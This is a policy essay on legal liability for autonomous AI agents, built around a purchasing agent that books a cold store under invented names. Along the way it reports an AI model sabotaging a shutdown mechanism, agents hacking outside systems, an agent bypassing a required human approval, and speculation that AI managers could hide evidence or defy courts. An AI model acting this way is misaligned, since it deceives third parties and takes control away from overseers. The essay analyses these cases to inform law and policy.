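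A verified ID may still identify the wrong person, because people can lend their IDs and thieves can steal them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed.

Some AI agents may have no owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers after its owner dies. For these cases, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or cancel its registration.

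The comparison with a ship is weaker than it looks, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour. A court that seizes one copy of a program may have seized nothing worth selling. Ownerless AI agents may also be rare for now, because a dead person's property normally passes to somebody and the hosting company knows which account pays the bills. The heirs may not know that the AI agent exists, however. Ownerless agents could also become more common. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research published by Anthropic in October 2026 on models that may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

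### Coming back under a new name

A person who loses a licence can't easily become someone else. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls this "identity friction" and points out that AI agents lack it, because a sanctioned agent can potentially clone itself and get new credentials. Company directors do something similar when they abandon an indebted company and carry on the business through a new one, known as a phoenix company.

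If the registry cancels the AI agent's registration after the strawberries rot, the distributor pays $500 for a new one and loses about $3,500 in earnings during a week without the agent. With a total penalty of about $4,000, the usual checks would save the distributor an average of only $32 a month, so it wouldn't buy them. The penalty has to attach to the distributor, and preferably to its owners, rather than to the software.

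Registrars could record who created each AI agent and put new ones from a sanctioned operator on probation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also describes a stricter design, in which an AI agent can register only if another party agrees to supervise it. After an incident, the supervisor would lose standing too, and registrars would look harder at other AI agents from the same source. That makes it difficult to start over with a new agent, but it also hurts people who had no part in the harm. If one distributor gives reckless instructions to a good AI agent, packers may stop trusting the agents used by a thousand other customers of the same vendor.

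### What identification costs in privacy

A system that can trace harmful actions can also trace harmless ones. Websites could use an assistant's ID to track its owner across the internet, as they do with cookies, and an assistant that runs for years would reveal a lot about what its owner likes. Governments could demand the names of people whose AI agents publish criticism. People who want to report wrongdoing at work might decide not to risk it. A leaked database would show criminals which AI agents are worth attacking.

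Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only when there is a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The packer would learn only that a real person or company was responsible for the AI agent. *How to Count AIs* compares this to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. But it also proposes a public record of who owns the companies through which AI agents would act. If anyone can look up the owner from the company's number, the packer can too, and the intermediary no longer keeps the name private.

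The matplotlib case is a good argument for an intermediary. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A public register would have given the operator's name to everyone who was angry about the post. With an intermediary, Shambaugh could have asked for the name so that he could sue. Somebody would still have to decide which requests justify disclosing a name, and Chan, Wei and colleagues leave that question open.

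### Thin and thick identity

Everything described so far helps with thin identity, which ties an AI agent's actions to a human being. The term comes from *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They argue that the law will also need thick identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with a consistent set of goals, so that the law can penalise it directly.

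Some owners will be dead, abroad or unable to pay, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib are more concerned about owners who take every reasonable precaution and still can't prevent the harm. An AI agent's goals emerge from its training and instructions in ways that nobody fully understands, and watching every decision it makes could cost more than the agent is worth. Arbel and his colleagues ask readers to imagine that a Walmart employee murders several people and the law can hold only Walmart liable. The company may have had no way to foresee the killings, but the employee could have chosen not to commit them.

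A penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goal that led to the harm. One illustration uses twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish them both. With AI agents, it is hard to tell which case applies. Copies of an assistant might act as one or compete with each other, and researchers can't yet tell which by looking inside the model.

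### A company run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib try to avoid this puzzle by proposing AI-run companies called "algorithmic corporations". Such a company would be registered to identifiable human owners, and could hold assets, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would give a master key to an AI manager, which could sign limited permissions for other AI agents. Anything signed with a valid key would count as the company's act. If an agent with permission to open accounts used false names, the company couldn't argue that the agent was acting for its own purposes rather than the company's.

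The incentive to avoid damages rests on what they call the resource constraint: no AI agent can pursue a goal without computing power, and most need money too. The constraint also gives the AI manager a reason to reserve important permissions for AI agents that share its goals. Suppose the manager has to book a flight to Istanbul, and an otherwise identical copy wants to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy compare prices for cars to the airport, but wouldn't let it spend the travel budget. Managers will sometimes misjudge this, and their companies will waste their money and close. Over time, the surviving companies should be those that behave like a single actor with stable goals, so courts wouldn't have to work out how many AI agents each company contains.

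One objection is that this treats software as if it had human desires and fears. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that a system that pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles will also adapt to penalties, whether or not it feels anything. Their online simulation lets visitors watch language models change their choices as the payoffs change. This is a fair answer to the objection, but a model that responds to penalties in a game may not take damages into account when doing an ordinary task such as buying strawberries.

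They also cite tests by Palisade Research, though to make a different point. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments, and models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told they would never run again. This prospect therefore seems to affect some models. But these models protected themselves by interfering with human control, which developers want to prevent. A market that rewards AI managers for guarding their resources might favour models with more of this tendency. AI managers might also hide evidence to protect the company's money, as some human managers do.

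Another worry is that an AI agent might behave well only until it is rich enough to get away with behaving badly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that courts could see and confiscate a registered company's assets, that an agent making money lawfully would have less reason to rebel, and that other AI-run companies would want to protect the system they trade in. The first answer assumes that courts would remain stronger than the company, but the worry is that they might not. Critics might also fear that AI-run companies would come to own much of the economy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few technology firms, and that voters could tax AI-run companies and limit what they do.

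### A new defendant or a new shield?

Whether such a company would help the packer depends on who would pay without it. Suppose the packer loses $2 million, the law makes deployers strictly liable, the AI-run company has $300,000, and its owner was not at fault. The packer would collect the following amounts.

| Who is behind the AI agent? | No AI-run company | AI-run company with limited liability | AI-run company whose owner is also liable |
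|---|---|---|---|
| A distributor with $5 million | $2 million | $300,000 | $2 million |
| An owner abroad whom the packer can't sue | Nothing | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| An operator who refuses to register | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The company is a useful extra defendant when nobody can reach the owner. When the owner is known and solvent, limited liability costs the packer $1.7 million. The cap on the Roman peculium had the same drawback. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib still favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use the new form. They point out that owners would remain liable for their own negligence and for wrongs they ordered. Courts could also make owners pay if they had put too little money into the company, mixed its funds with their own, or used it to conceal fraud.

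Owners have a reason to keep such a company poor, and they could also weaken the incentive the whole proposal depends on. The article acknowledges in a footnote that an owner who doesn't share the AI manager's goals might take out all the company's assets as dividends and close it.

The proposal looks better as a deterrent to deliberate misconduct. Suppose inventing customers lowers the price of strawberries by 10 cents a kilogram, which saves $4,000 on a week's 40 tonnes. An AI manager that could lose $300,000 would expect to gain only if it thought packers would trace fewer than about one in 75 incidents. The distributor's checks are expensive because people have to catch the AI agent's misconduct, while the agent can avoid it just by not inventing customers. So $300,000 is far too little to make a distributor buy the checks, but it might be enough to deter an AI manager, if the manager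 responds to the threat at all.

The law can get this benefit without protecting the owner. If the company pays first and the owner covers the rest, the AI manager still has $300,000 to lose and the packer can still collect $2 million from a solvent distributor. Fewer people would choose to set up such companies, but that wouldn't matter if the legislature made registration compulsory.

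## Developer, deployer or user: who should be the sponsor

A chain of signed permissions could help the packer identify the distributor, the vendor and the developer, but the packer would still have to find out which of them owes it $2 million. Who has to pay also affects prevention, because each company can stop some harms that the others can't.

### What each party can prevent

IMDA's working group listed what each party controls. The developer chooses the training data, tests the model for dangerous behaviour, and can train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. The developer can also cut off a customer who uses the model through its servers, but not one who has downloaded it. The vendor writes the AI agent's standing instructions, picks its tools, and can build in limits or requests for approval. Another company may supply a tool, such as the software that lets an AI agent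 click through websites. The supplier has to make the tool work properly, but doesn't control when the AI agent uses it.

The deployer decides what the AI agent is for, which systems it can reach and who supervises it. The user gives it instructions and approves its actions when it asks. At the distributor, the user is an employee, so the distributor is vicariously liable if she is careless. A consumer with an AI assistant has no employer to pay for mistakes, and usually can't change much except the instructions.

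Parties further down the chain thus know more about the task but have less power over the model. The developer could have made its model less willing to deceive people, but it didn't know that 400 tonnes was ten times what this distributor needed. The distributor knew that but couldn't retrain the model.

### The strawberries under four rules

Suppose the vendor should have tested its AI agent for false accounts, the distributor should have read the log, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the distributor. The vendor and the developer can pay any judgment, but the distributor has only $300,000.

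One rule would make the deployer pay, whether or not it was careless. Here the deployer is the distributor, which chose to use the AI agent, profits from it, and is probably the company the packer can find most easily. The packer would have to prove that the agent was the distributor's and caused the loss, but would collect only $300,000.

A second rule would make the developer strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives the main reason for focusing on developers, which is that almost nobody else has access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is safe. Developers also tend to be richer than food distributors. But the packer would have to prove that the AI agent ran on this developer's model and caused the loss, and it might need the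 distributor's records to do so.

Fault-based liability makes each company pay for its own carelessness, so it rewards companies that take care. But the packer would have to prove negligence against each company separately. If each company paid only its own share, the packer would collect $1.2 million from the vendor and $300,000 from the distributor. If everyone had been careful, it would collect nothing.

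Under the last rule, the law names one company to pay the victim at once and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If it names the developer, the packer has to prove no more than under strict liability. The developer pays $2 million and recovers $1.5 million, so it loses $500,000 even though it wasn't careless. The developer, rather than the packer, has to prove fault and deal with companies that can't pay.

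| Rule | What the packer collects | Who bears the loss in the end | What the packer collects if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | $300,000 | Distributor $300,000, packer $1.7 million | $300,000 |
| Developer strictly liable | $2 million | Developer $2 million | $2 million |
| Liability by fault | $1.5 million | Vendor $1.2 million, distributor $300,000, packer $500,000 | Nothing |
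| Developer pays first | $2 million | Vendor $1.2 million, distributor $300,000, developer $500,000 | $2 million |

### How each rule would change what companies do

Suppose 1,000 distributors run AI agents built on the same model. As before, each agent has a 1% chance a month of causing a $2 million loss, and checks that cost the distributor $10,000 cut the average harm from $20,000 to $4,000. The developer could instead spend $2 million a month on retraining, which would cut the chance to 0.4% for every agent. That costs $2,000 per distributor and leaves an average harm of $8,000. The total is $10,000, compared with $14,000 for the checks. Doing both isn't worthwhile, because if the checks still caught four out of five false reservations, they would save only $6,400 and cost $10,000.

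A strictly liable developer would retrain the model, because this would save it $12 million a month in damages. If only the distributors are liable, none of them will pay $2 million to improve the developer's model. But a distributor that can cover its losses would be $6,000 a month better off with the retrained model than with its own checks. All 1,000 together would therefore pay up to $6 million a month more for it, which would give the developer a good reason to retrain the model even though it isn't liable.

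This works only if distributors can tell which model is safer and have enough money to lose. A distributor with $300,000 would save only $1,800 a month by switching to the retrained model, so the 1,000 distributors together would offer at most $1.8 million, less than the retraining costs.

Making only the developer liable creates the opposite problem. Suppose each distributor could save $1,000 a month by telling its AI agent to get the lowest price by any means, and this doubled the risk from 0.4% to 0.8%. The average harm would rise by $8,000, but the developer would pay for it, so the distributors would give the instruction. The developer could charge such customers more, but it would have to read their instructions to identify them, which many businesses wouldn't allow.

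If one company pays first and then recovers from the others according to fault, every company has a reason to be careful, as long as recovering the money is practical. The best company to pay first is probably one that victims can easily identify and that the law requires to carry insurance. For business purchases, that would be the deployer. For a consumer's assistant, it would be the vendor, because few consumers could pay a $2 million claim or would think to insure against one.

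If nobody was careless, whoever paid first has nobody to recover from.

### Singapore's working group on unforeseeable actions

Singapore's working group spent a lot of time on such cases. It had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DBS Bank. They met between March and May 2026, and the paper records their disagreements without recommending a policy. It covers only private law, not criminal penalties or data protection.

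A majority thought that the common law, which judges develop case by case, could deal with many harms from AI agents. They pointed out that judges had already applied it successfully to trading programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to update its security credentials and lost access to outside market prices. As a result, a trading program run by another company, B2C2, sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, but could do so only if B2C2 had known about the mistake.

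Singapore's highest court held that the trades were binding. Most of the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, and he hadn't known of any mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader seeing these prices would recognise an obvious error.

The majority's approach suits programs that follow fixed rules. An AI agent may do something its programmer never considered. If only the programmer's thoughts matter, a company could disclaim anything unexpected its agent did. The dissenting approach avoids this, but the group worried that it would make contracts less certain, because a court would decide afterwards what was commercially reasonable.

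The group tested negligence law on the case of Alice, whose AI assistant hacked a cloud provider to book her a class. The assistant's supplier had warned in its terms that the assistant might act unexpectedly and that users were responsible for what it did. Some members suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and the group doubted that such a user should have to watch a general-purpose assistant constantly. The company behind the browser tool also had a good defence, since the tool had carried out exactly the actions the model selected, but the company might have been able to block websites known to be harmful.

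The victim's own conduct could matter too. The group assumed that the cloud provider's security met industry standards, but asked whether businesses should also guard against AI agents in particular, for example with tests that keep software out. It expected the answer to change as AI agents become more common. This could count against the packer, because its website let strangers reserve the whole cold store for free.

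The assistant's written reasoning would help clear Alice, because it showed the assistant considering her instruction to ask first and going ahead anyway. More careful instructions would apparently have made no difference. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached a decision, so the group didn't think courts could rely on it as proof. The group also heard about a real AI agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a software fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval.

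Members disagreed about who should pay when an AI agent does something unforeseeable. One view was that the problem is smaller than it looks, because negligence law generally requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it happens. A company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose people money. Some members went further, arguing that everybody knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, so whoever builds, deploys or uses one has accepted that risk. But the group thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless the law specified which type of harm must be foreseeable.

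The first argument may be enough for the packer, because unsold fruit is an ordinary result of bad buying, even if the false names were a surprise. It is less helpful to the people whose data the cloud provider held, because identity theft is an unusual result of booking a class.

Strict liability would avoid the question. Some members saw an analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir's owner had to pay after its water burst into a neighbouring mine, even though he hadn't been careless. Others didn't want to call AI agents dangerous in this sense. Possible compromises included applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or to consumer cases, capping the damages, and limiting the number of steps between the AI agent and the victim. With a limit of one step, the packer could claim, but a jam factory that ran out of the packer's strawberries couldn't.

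The group left the choice open but listed factors that might guide it, including who benefits from the AI agent, what warnings people received, who is insured, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI agent. On most of these, the distributor has a weaker case than the packer. The distributor used the AI agent to save money, while the packer didn't know it was dealing with one. The group also thought control over the most advanced AI agents might shift towards developers, which would strengthen the case for making them pay.

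### Britain's sponsor for self-driving cars

Britain has already created a legal sponsor for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the company that wrote the driving software. This company is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle keeps meeting the safety test for authorisation. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If it breaks the rules, the government can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives while the system is in control.

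Someone injured by a self-driving car doesn't usually have to sue the authorised company. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the vehicle's insurer pays civil claims under an earlier Act of 2018. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government may also order the authorised company to provide redress if it has broken a requirement and road users have suffered loss, "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

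The scheme therefore makes the insurer responsible for compensation and the company that can change the software responsible for prevention. A similar scheme for purchasing agents would probably authorise the vendor, because it assembles and updates the software. The distributor would buy the insurance, and the packer would claim from the insurer without having to work out which company was careless.

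Cars are easier to regulate this way because driving is a fairly well-defined task. The Act's standard is based on careful and competent human drivers, and everyone has some idea of what that means, but there is no such standard for a general-purpose assistant. A car also leaves the factory with its controls in place, whereas the distributor can give its AI agent new tools and instructions after a regulator has approved it. This approach fits best where an AI agent does one job with a fixed set of tools, and the vendor would have to apply for approval again before adding more.

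Nobody knows yet how well the Act works. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, noted that most of it was not yet in force. In September 2026, Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare that the government aimed to implement it in 2027.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A developer may also be liable if its model is a defective component of a vendor's AI agent. Where technical complexity makes proof extremely difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

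But only individuals can claim under the directive, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or lost personal data, so the packer, as a company, cannot. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have been more useful to it. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so businesses in the packer's position must rely on each country's own law.

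California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing as a defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but it creates no new claim. The packer would still have to prove that the distributor, vendor or developer was negligent.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) also depended on fault. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a death in the family, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced fare afterwards. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline owed its customer a duty and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650. The decision sensibly made a deployer pay, but it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a customer who relied on information on the airline's own website, and the packer has no such relationship with the distributor.

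In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that a vendor's hiring software discriminated by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their agent and directly liable. The ruling didn't decide whether any discrimination had occurred. It rests on employment statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it would be hard to extend beyond employment. Still, it gives vendors reason to worry that they can't leave all the liability to their customers. IMDA's group cited the case when it asked whether a vendor whose service acts for its customers should have to comply with such laws itself.

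### Harm that nobody intended

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Some of the incidents happened while the companies were testing the models. If a person had done the same, prosecutors could have charged them with a crime. But the main American hacking law requires intent. The company that ran the test presumably didn't intend the model to harm an outsider, and the model isn't a legal person whose intentions could count.

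*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that when an AI agent does something of this kind, "no one could be liable under current law". The gap is smaller in civil law, where a victim can often sue for negligence instead, but the packer still faces one because it would have trouble proving either deceit or negligence. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both apply to AI agents. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

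Who is liable matters more because the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences if they didn't.

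*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who is liable for a rogue AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. Bessent's statement implies that the developer should pay, but existing law doesn't clearly require it to. A policy of relying on lawsuits may therefore need new legislation. Without it, companies can't estimate what they might owe, and the first victims will have to pay for years of litigation to find out.

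### What the American bills would change

Several members of Congress have proposed answers, none of which had become law by early December 2026. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the intent gap. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two tests the bill would add to the hacking law. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its AI agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

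Many advanced models can hack, so developers could rarely claim that they had no reason to know theirs could. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That test is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a crime, and Murphy says that executives could go to prison. Unlike damages, the threat of prison can deter the managers of a company that has no money. But the bill covers only hacking. The strawberry-buying AI agent opened accounts that anyone could open, so the bill would probably not help the packer.

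The packer would have a better chance under the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), a discussion draft that the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released six days later. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is roughly the second of the four rules, so it would encourage retraining but do little about a distributor's reckless instructions. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies too, so it wouldn't rely on lawsuits alone.

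Under an older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, a deployer may be held liable in place of the developer, and to the same extent, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. But the deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This seems a reasonable way to protect victims when a developer is bankrupt or abroad, though it works less well if the deployer is a distributor with $300,000.

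The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for American states. One, on product liability, would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The developer, distributor and vendor would be jointly liable if the model was defective and each helped cause the harm, so the packer could collect the full $2 million from the developer. A court would then divide the damages among the companies based on how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The developer couldn't use contracts to make the other companies cover its share.

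The developer could escape liability if somebody else had substantially altered the model, but it would have to prove that the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning or new instructions wouldn't count as a substantial alteration, so a vendor that told the AI agent to buy fruit cheaply would not take over the developer's liability.

The packer would still have to show a defect, so the bill is less strict than it first appears. It would help by directing courts to ask whether the developer had tested the model properly and whether a person could realistically have stopped the AI agent in time. A control that is impractical in real conditions would not defeat the claim, and an approval button that interrupts the head of purchasing fifty times a day might count as impractical. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and the court could assume that any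 missing records would have supported the victim. But the bill doesn't define harm, so a state's usual rules against claims for purely financial loss might still defeat the packer's claim.

The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophes, even if the model had no defect and the developer was not careless. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Deployers, vendors and users would not be liable under this bill, but they could still be liable under other laws. A developer that released its model for anyone to download would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

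One packer's loss is far below these limits. But if a faulty update made 1,000 AI agents ruin 1,000 packers' strawberries in the same month, the damage would come to $2 billion, and the developer would be strictly liable for all of it, provided that rotten fruit counts as damaged property. If the update reached only 400 packers, they would lose $800 million in total and would have to prove fault or a defect. The limit makes some sense if it is meant to deal with losses that no distributor or insurer could cover. But each packer's right to compensation would depend on how many others had suffered the same loss.

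## How sponsors avoid liability without reducing harm

A company that expects to pay for harm can reduce what it owes by causing less harm, but it is often cheaper to make the harm harder to prove or to arrange for someone else to be liable.

### Not looking

Suppose the distributor keeps only brief records of what its AI agent does. As before, the agent has a 1% chance each month of costing a packer $2 million, but the packer has only a one-in-five chance of proving that the distributor's agent caused the loss. Under strict liability, the distributor expects to pay $4,000 a month.

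Detailed logs would cost the distributor $1,000 a month. By helping it find and fix faults, they would cut the chance of a false reservation to 0.6% and the average harm from $20,000 to $12,000. But a court can order the distributor to hand over the logs, so packers could then prove half of their cases. The distributor would expect to pay $6,000 in damages, plus $1,000 for the logs. Keeping the logs would therefore raise its monthly bill by $3,000, even though it would reduce the harm to packers by $8,000.

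The law professor Jennifer Arlen identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and the proportions above come from an example in Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Monitoring lowers a company's expected liability by preventing some wrongs and raises it by producing evidence of the others. If the second effect is larger, higher damages make monitoring more expensive for the company. Doubling damages to $4 million would mean that the logs cost the distributor an extra $5,000 a month instead of $3,000. Shavell's remedy for untraced harm, which is to multiply the damages, can therefore discourage monitoring unless the multiple falls when a company keeps better records.

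A company's own records can be used against it. Arlen and Kraakman describe how the American government built its case against the trading firm Princeton Newport partly from the firm's records and tapes of its traders' phone calls. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties, of the kind that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might also discourage monitoring within professional firms.

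Some precautions don't have this drawback. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make a wrong harder to commit, from policing measures, which make it more likely to be discovered. Blocking the AI agent from opening accounts is preventive and creates no evidence against the distributor, so strict liability still encourages it. Logs and investigations are policing measures. Tests are partly both. They help the distributor fix the agent, but the record of a failed test is evidence that the distributor knew about the problem. The earlier calculations of what the distributor would spend on checks assumed that the checks left no such evidence, so they were somewhat optimistic.

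A company may also collect evidence and then hide it. According to Kraakman's summary, C. Y. Cyrus Chu and Yingyi Qian showed in 1995 that an employer who is liable only if its employee was careless has a strong reason to withhold proof of the carelessness. Outsiders often can't get that proof any other way. If the law treated the AI agent like an employee, and the agent's written reasoning included a plan to hide behind invented names, the distributor would have a good reason to delete that reasoning every night. If the distributor were liable whether or not the agent did anything wrong, the reasoning would matter much less, but the distributor would still want to destroy the records that connect it to the accounts.

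Ramakrishnan applies this argument to the companies that train the most advanced models. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that its model can cause that kind of harm and that the developer knew. A jury may then award punitive damages on top of compensation. In one example, a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download its new model. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was, whereas use through the developer's own servers would leave a log. Allowing downloads may therefore expose the developer to less liability, even though it is riskier. Negligence gives the developer a reason to hesitate that strict liability doesn't, because a court might find the release careless.

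Testing can also help a developer in court. When a teenager's family sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. The family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. A careful developer with good results may therefore want a full record of its tests, but a developer has reason not to test if it expects bad results. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive to avoid testing especially worrying for AI because the companies that would be sued hold so much of the expertise about its dangers.

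The most direct remedy is to make proof depend less on the sponsor's own records. If signed permissions let packers trace every false reservation, the distributor would expect to pay $20,000 a month without detailed logs and $13,000 with them, including the cost of logging, so it would keep detailed logs. Courts could also presume that missing logs would have counted against the sponsor, as Yao suggests, but that presumption doesn't help a packer that doesn't know whose logs to request.

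### Giving up control

Employers are generally liable for harm caused by their employees but not by independent contractors, so a company can reduce its liability by supervising less. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this rule discourages organisations from controlling people directly, even when control is an efficient way to make them careful, and encourages organisations to hire contractors who can't pay damages.

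Suppose the distributor hires a small purchasing service with $500,000 in assets to run its AI agent. The service is strictly liable and adds its expected damages of $5,000 a month to its fee. For $1,000 a month, the distributor's own staff could review every large order and halve the expected damages. The fee would fall by $2,500, so the distributor would save $1,500 a month.

But suppose that reviewing orders gives the distributor enough control for a court to treat it as the service's employer. Packers could then collect the full $2 million from the distributor. Even with the risk halved, the average damages would be $10,000 a month, and the review would bring the total to $11,000. The distributor is better off paying the $5,000 and skipping the review. Packers then lose an average of $20,000 a month instead of $10,000, because reviewing orders would have increased the liability of the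 only party that knew how many strawberries it needed.

A company can give up control of an AI agent by buying a service that doesn't offer customers an activity log or an off switch, and later say truthfully that it had no way to intervene. It can also ignore AI agents that its employees set up without permission, while benefiting from the extra work those agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that this ignorance shouldn't protect directors. They have a duty to inform themselves about the company's affairs, so they ought to know about harm from unapproved AI agents.

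Outsourcing is a weaker legal defence than it may appear. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) disputes the common belief that companies can escape liability for others by using contractors or subsidiaries, and argues that respondeat superior remains an active doctrine. A company that kept the right to control a contractor's work gains no protection by leaving the contractor unsupervised, though a well-advised distributor would give up that right in the contract.

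A better rule would make the distributor pay whatever the purchasing service can't, whether or not it supervises. Its expected cost would then be $20,000 a month without the review and $11,000 with it, so it would do the review. But businesses would avoid small contractors, including careful ones, unless the contractors could show that they were insured. That seems acceptable for a service that runs AI agents on other companies' websites, but it would be much harder to justify for every plumber and haulage firm.

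### Moving the risk to a company with few assets

The distributor can also use a subsidiary, instead of an outside contractor, to limit what packers can collect. Suppose the distributor has $5 million and sets up a subsidiary with $100,000, which rents the AI agent and makes all the reservations. Shareholders are usually not liable for a company's debts, so a packer can normally take only the subsidiary's $100,000. The expected damages fall to $1,000 a month, and the $10,000 checks are no longer worth buying. Setting up the subsidiary therefore cuts the distributor's monthly cost of using the agent from $14,000 to $1,000.

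There is some evidence that companies respond to liability by moving dangerous work into small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries whose workers or neighbours may fall ill long after a dangerous exposure. A large company in such an industry has a strong reason to move the work, because the small firm may have closed by the time anybody gets sick. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that separating dangerous work in this way might be a significant problem.

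An increase in the number of small companies doesn't prove evasion, however. Stricter liability can raise established firms' costs and prices, which may make room for new firms that intend to pay their debts. Changes in the number of companies also can't show whether anyone handled chemicals less carefully.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared accidental releases of pollution across American states from 1987 to 1995, a period when some states made polluters strictly liable. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, but only in estimates that allowed for the possibility that pollution also influenced which states adopted it. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number hadn't necessarily grown. Dangerous work may therefore have moved to companies with less to lose, even if nobody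 created new companies to do it.

AI agents make this evasion easier because a company that runs a purchasing agent needs only a login and a bank account, while one that handles dangerous chemicals needs a plant, which a court can sell. The distributor could set up a separate company for each packer, with $5,000 in each. But false reservations come to light within weeks, so the distributor can't count on closing the company before then. Slower harms, such as a security flaw that an AI agent leaves in a customer's software, can surface after the company has closed, like the diseases that Ringleb and Wiggins had in mind.

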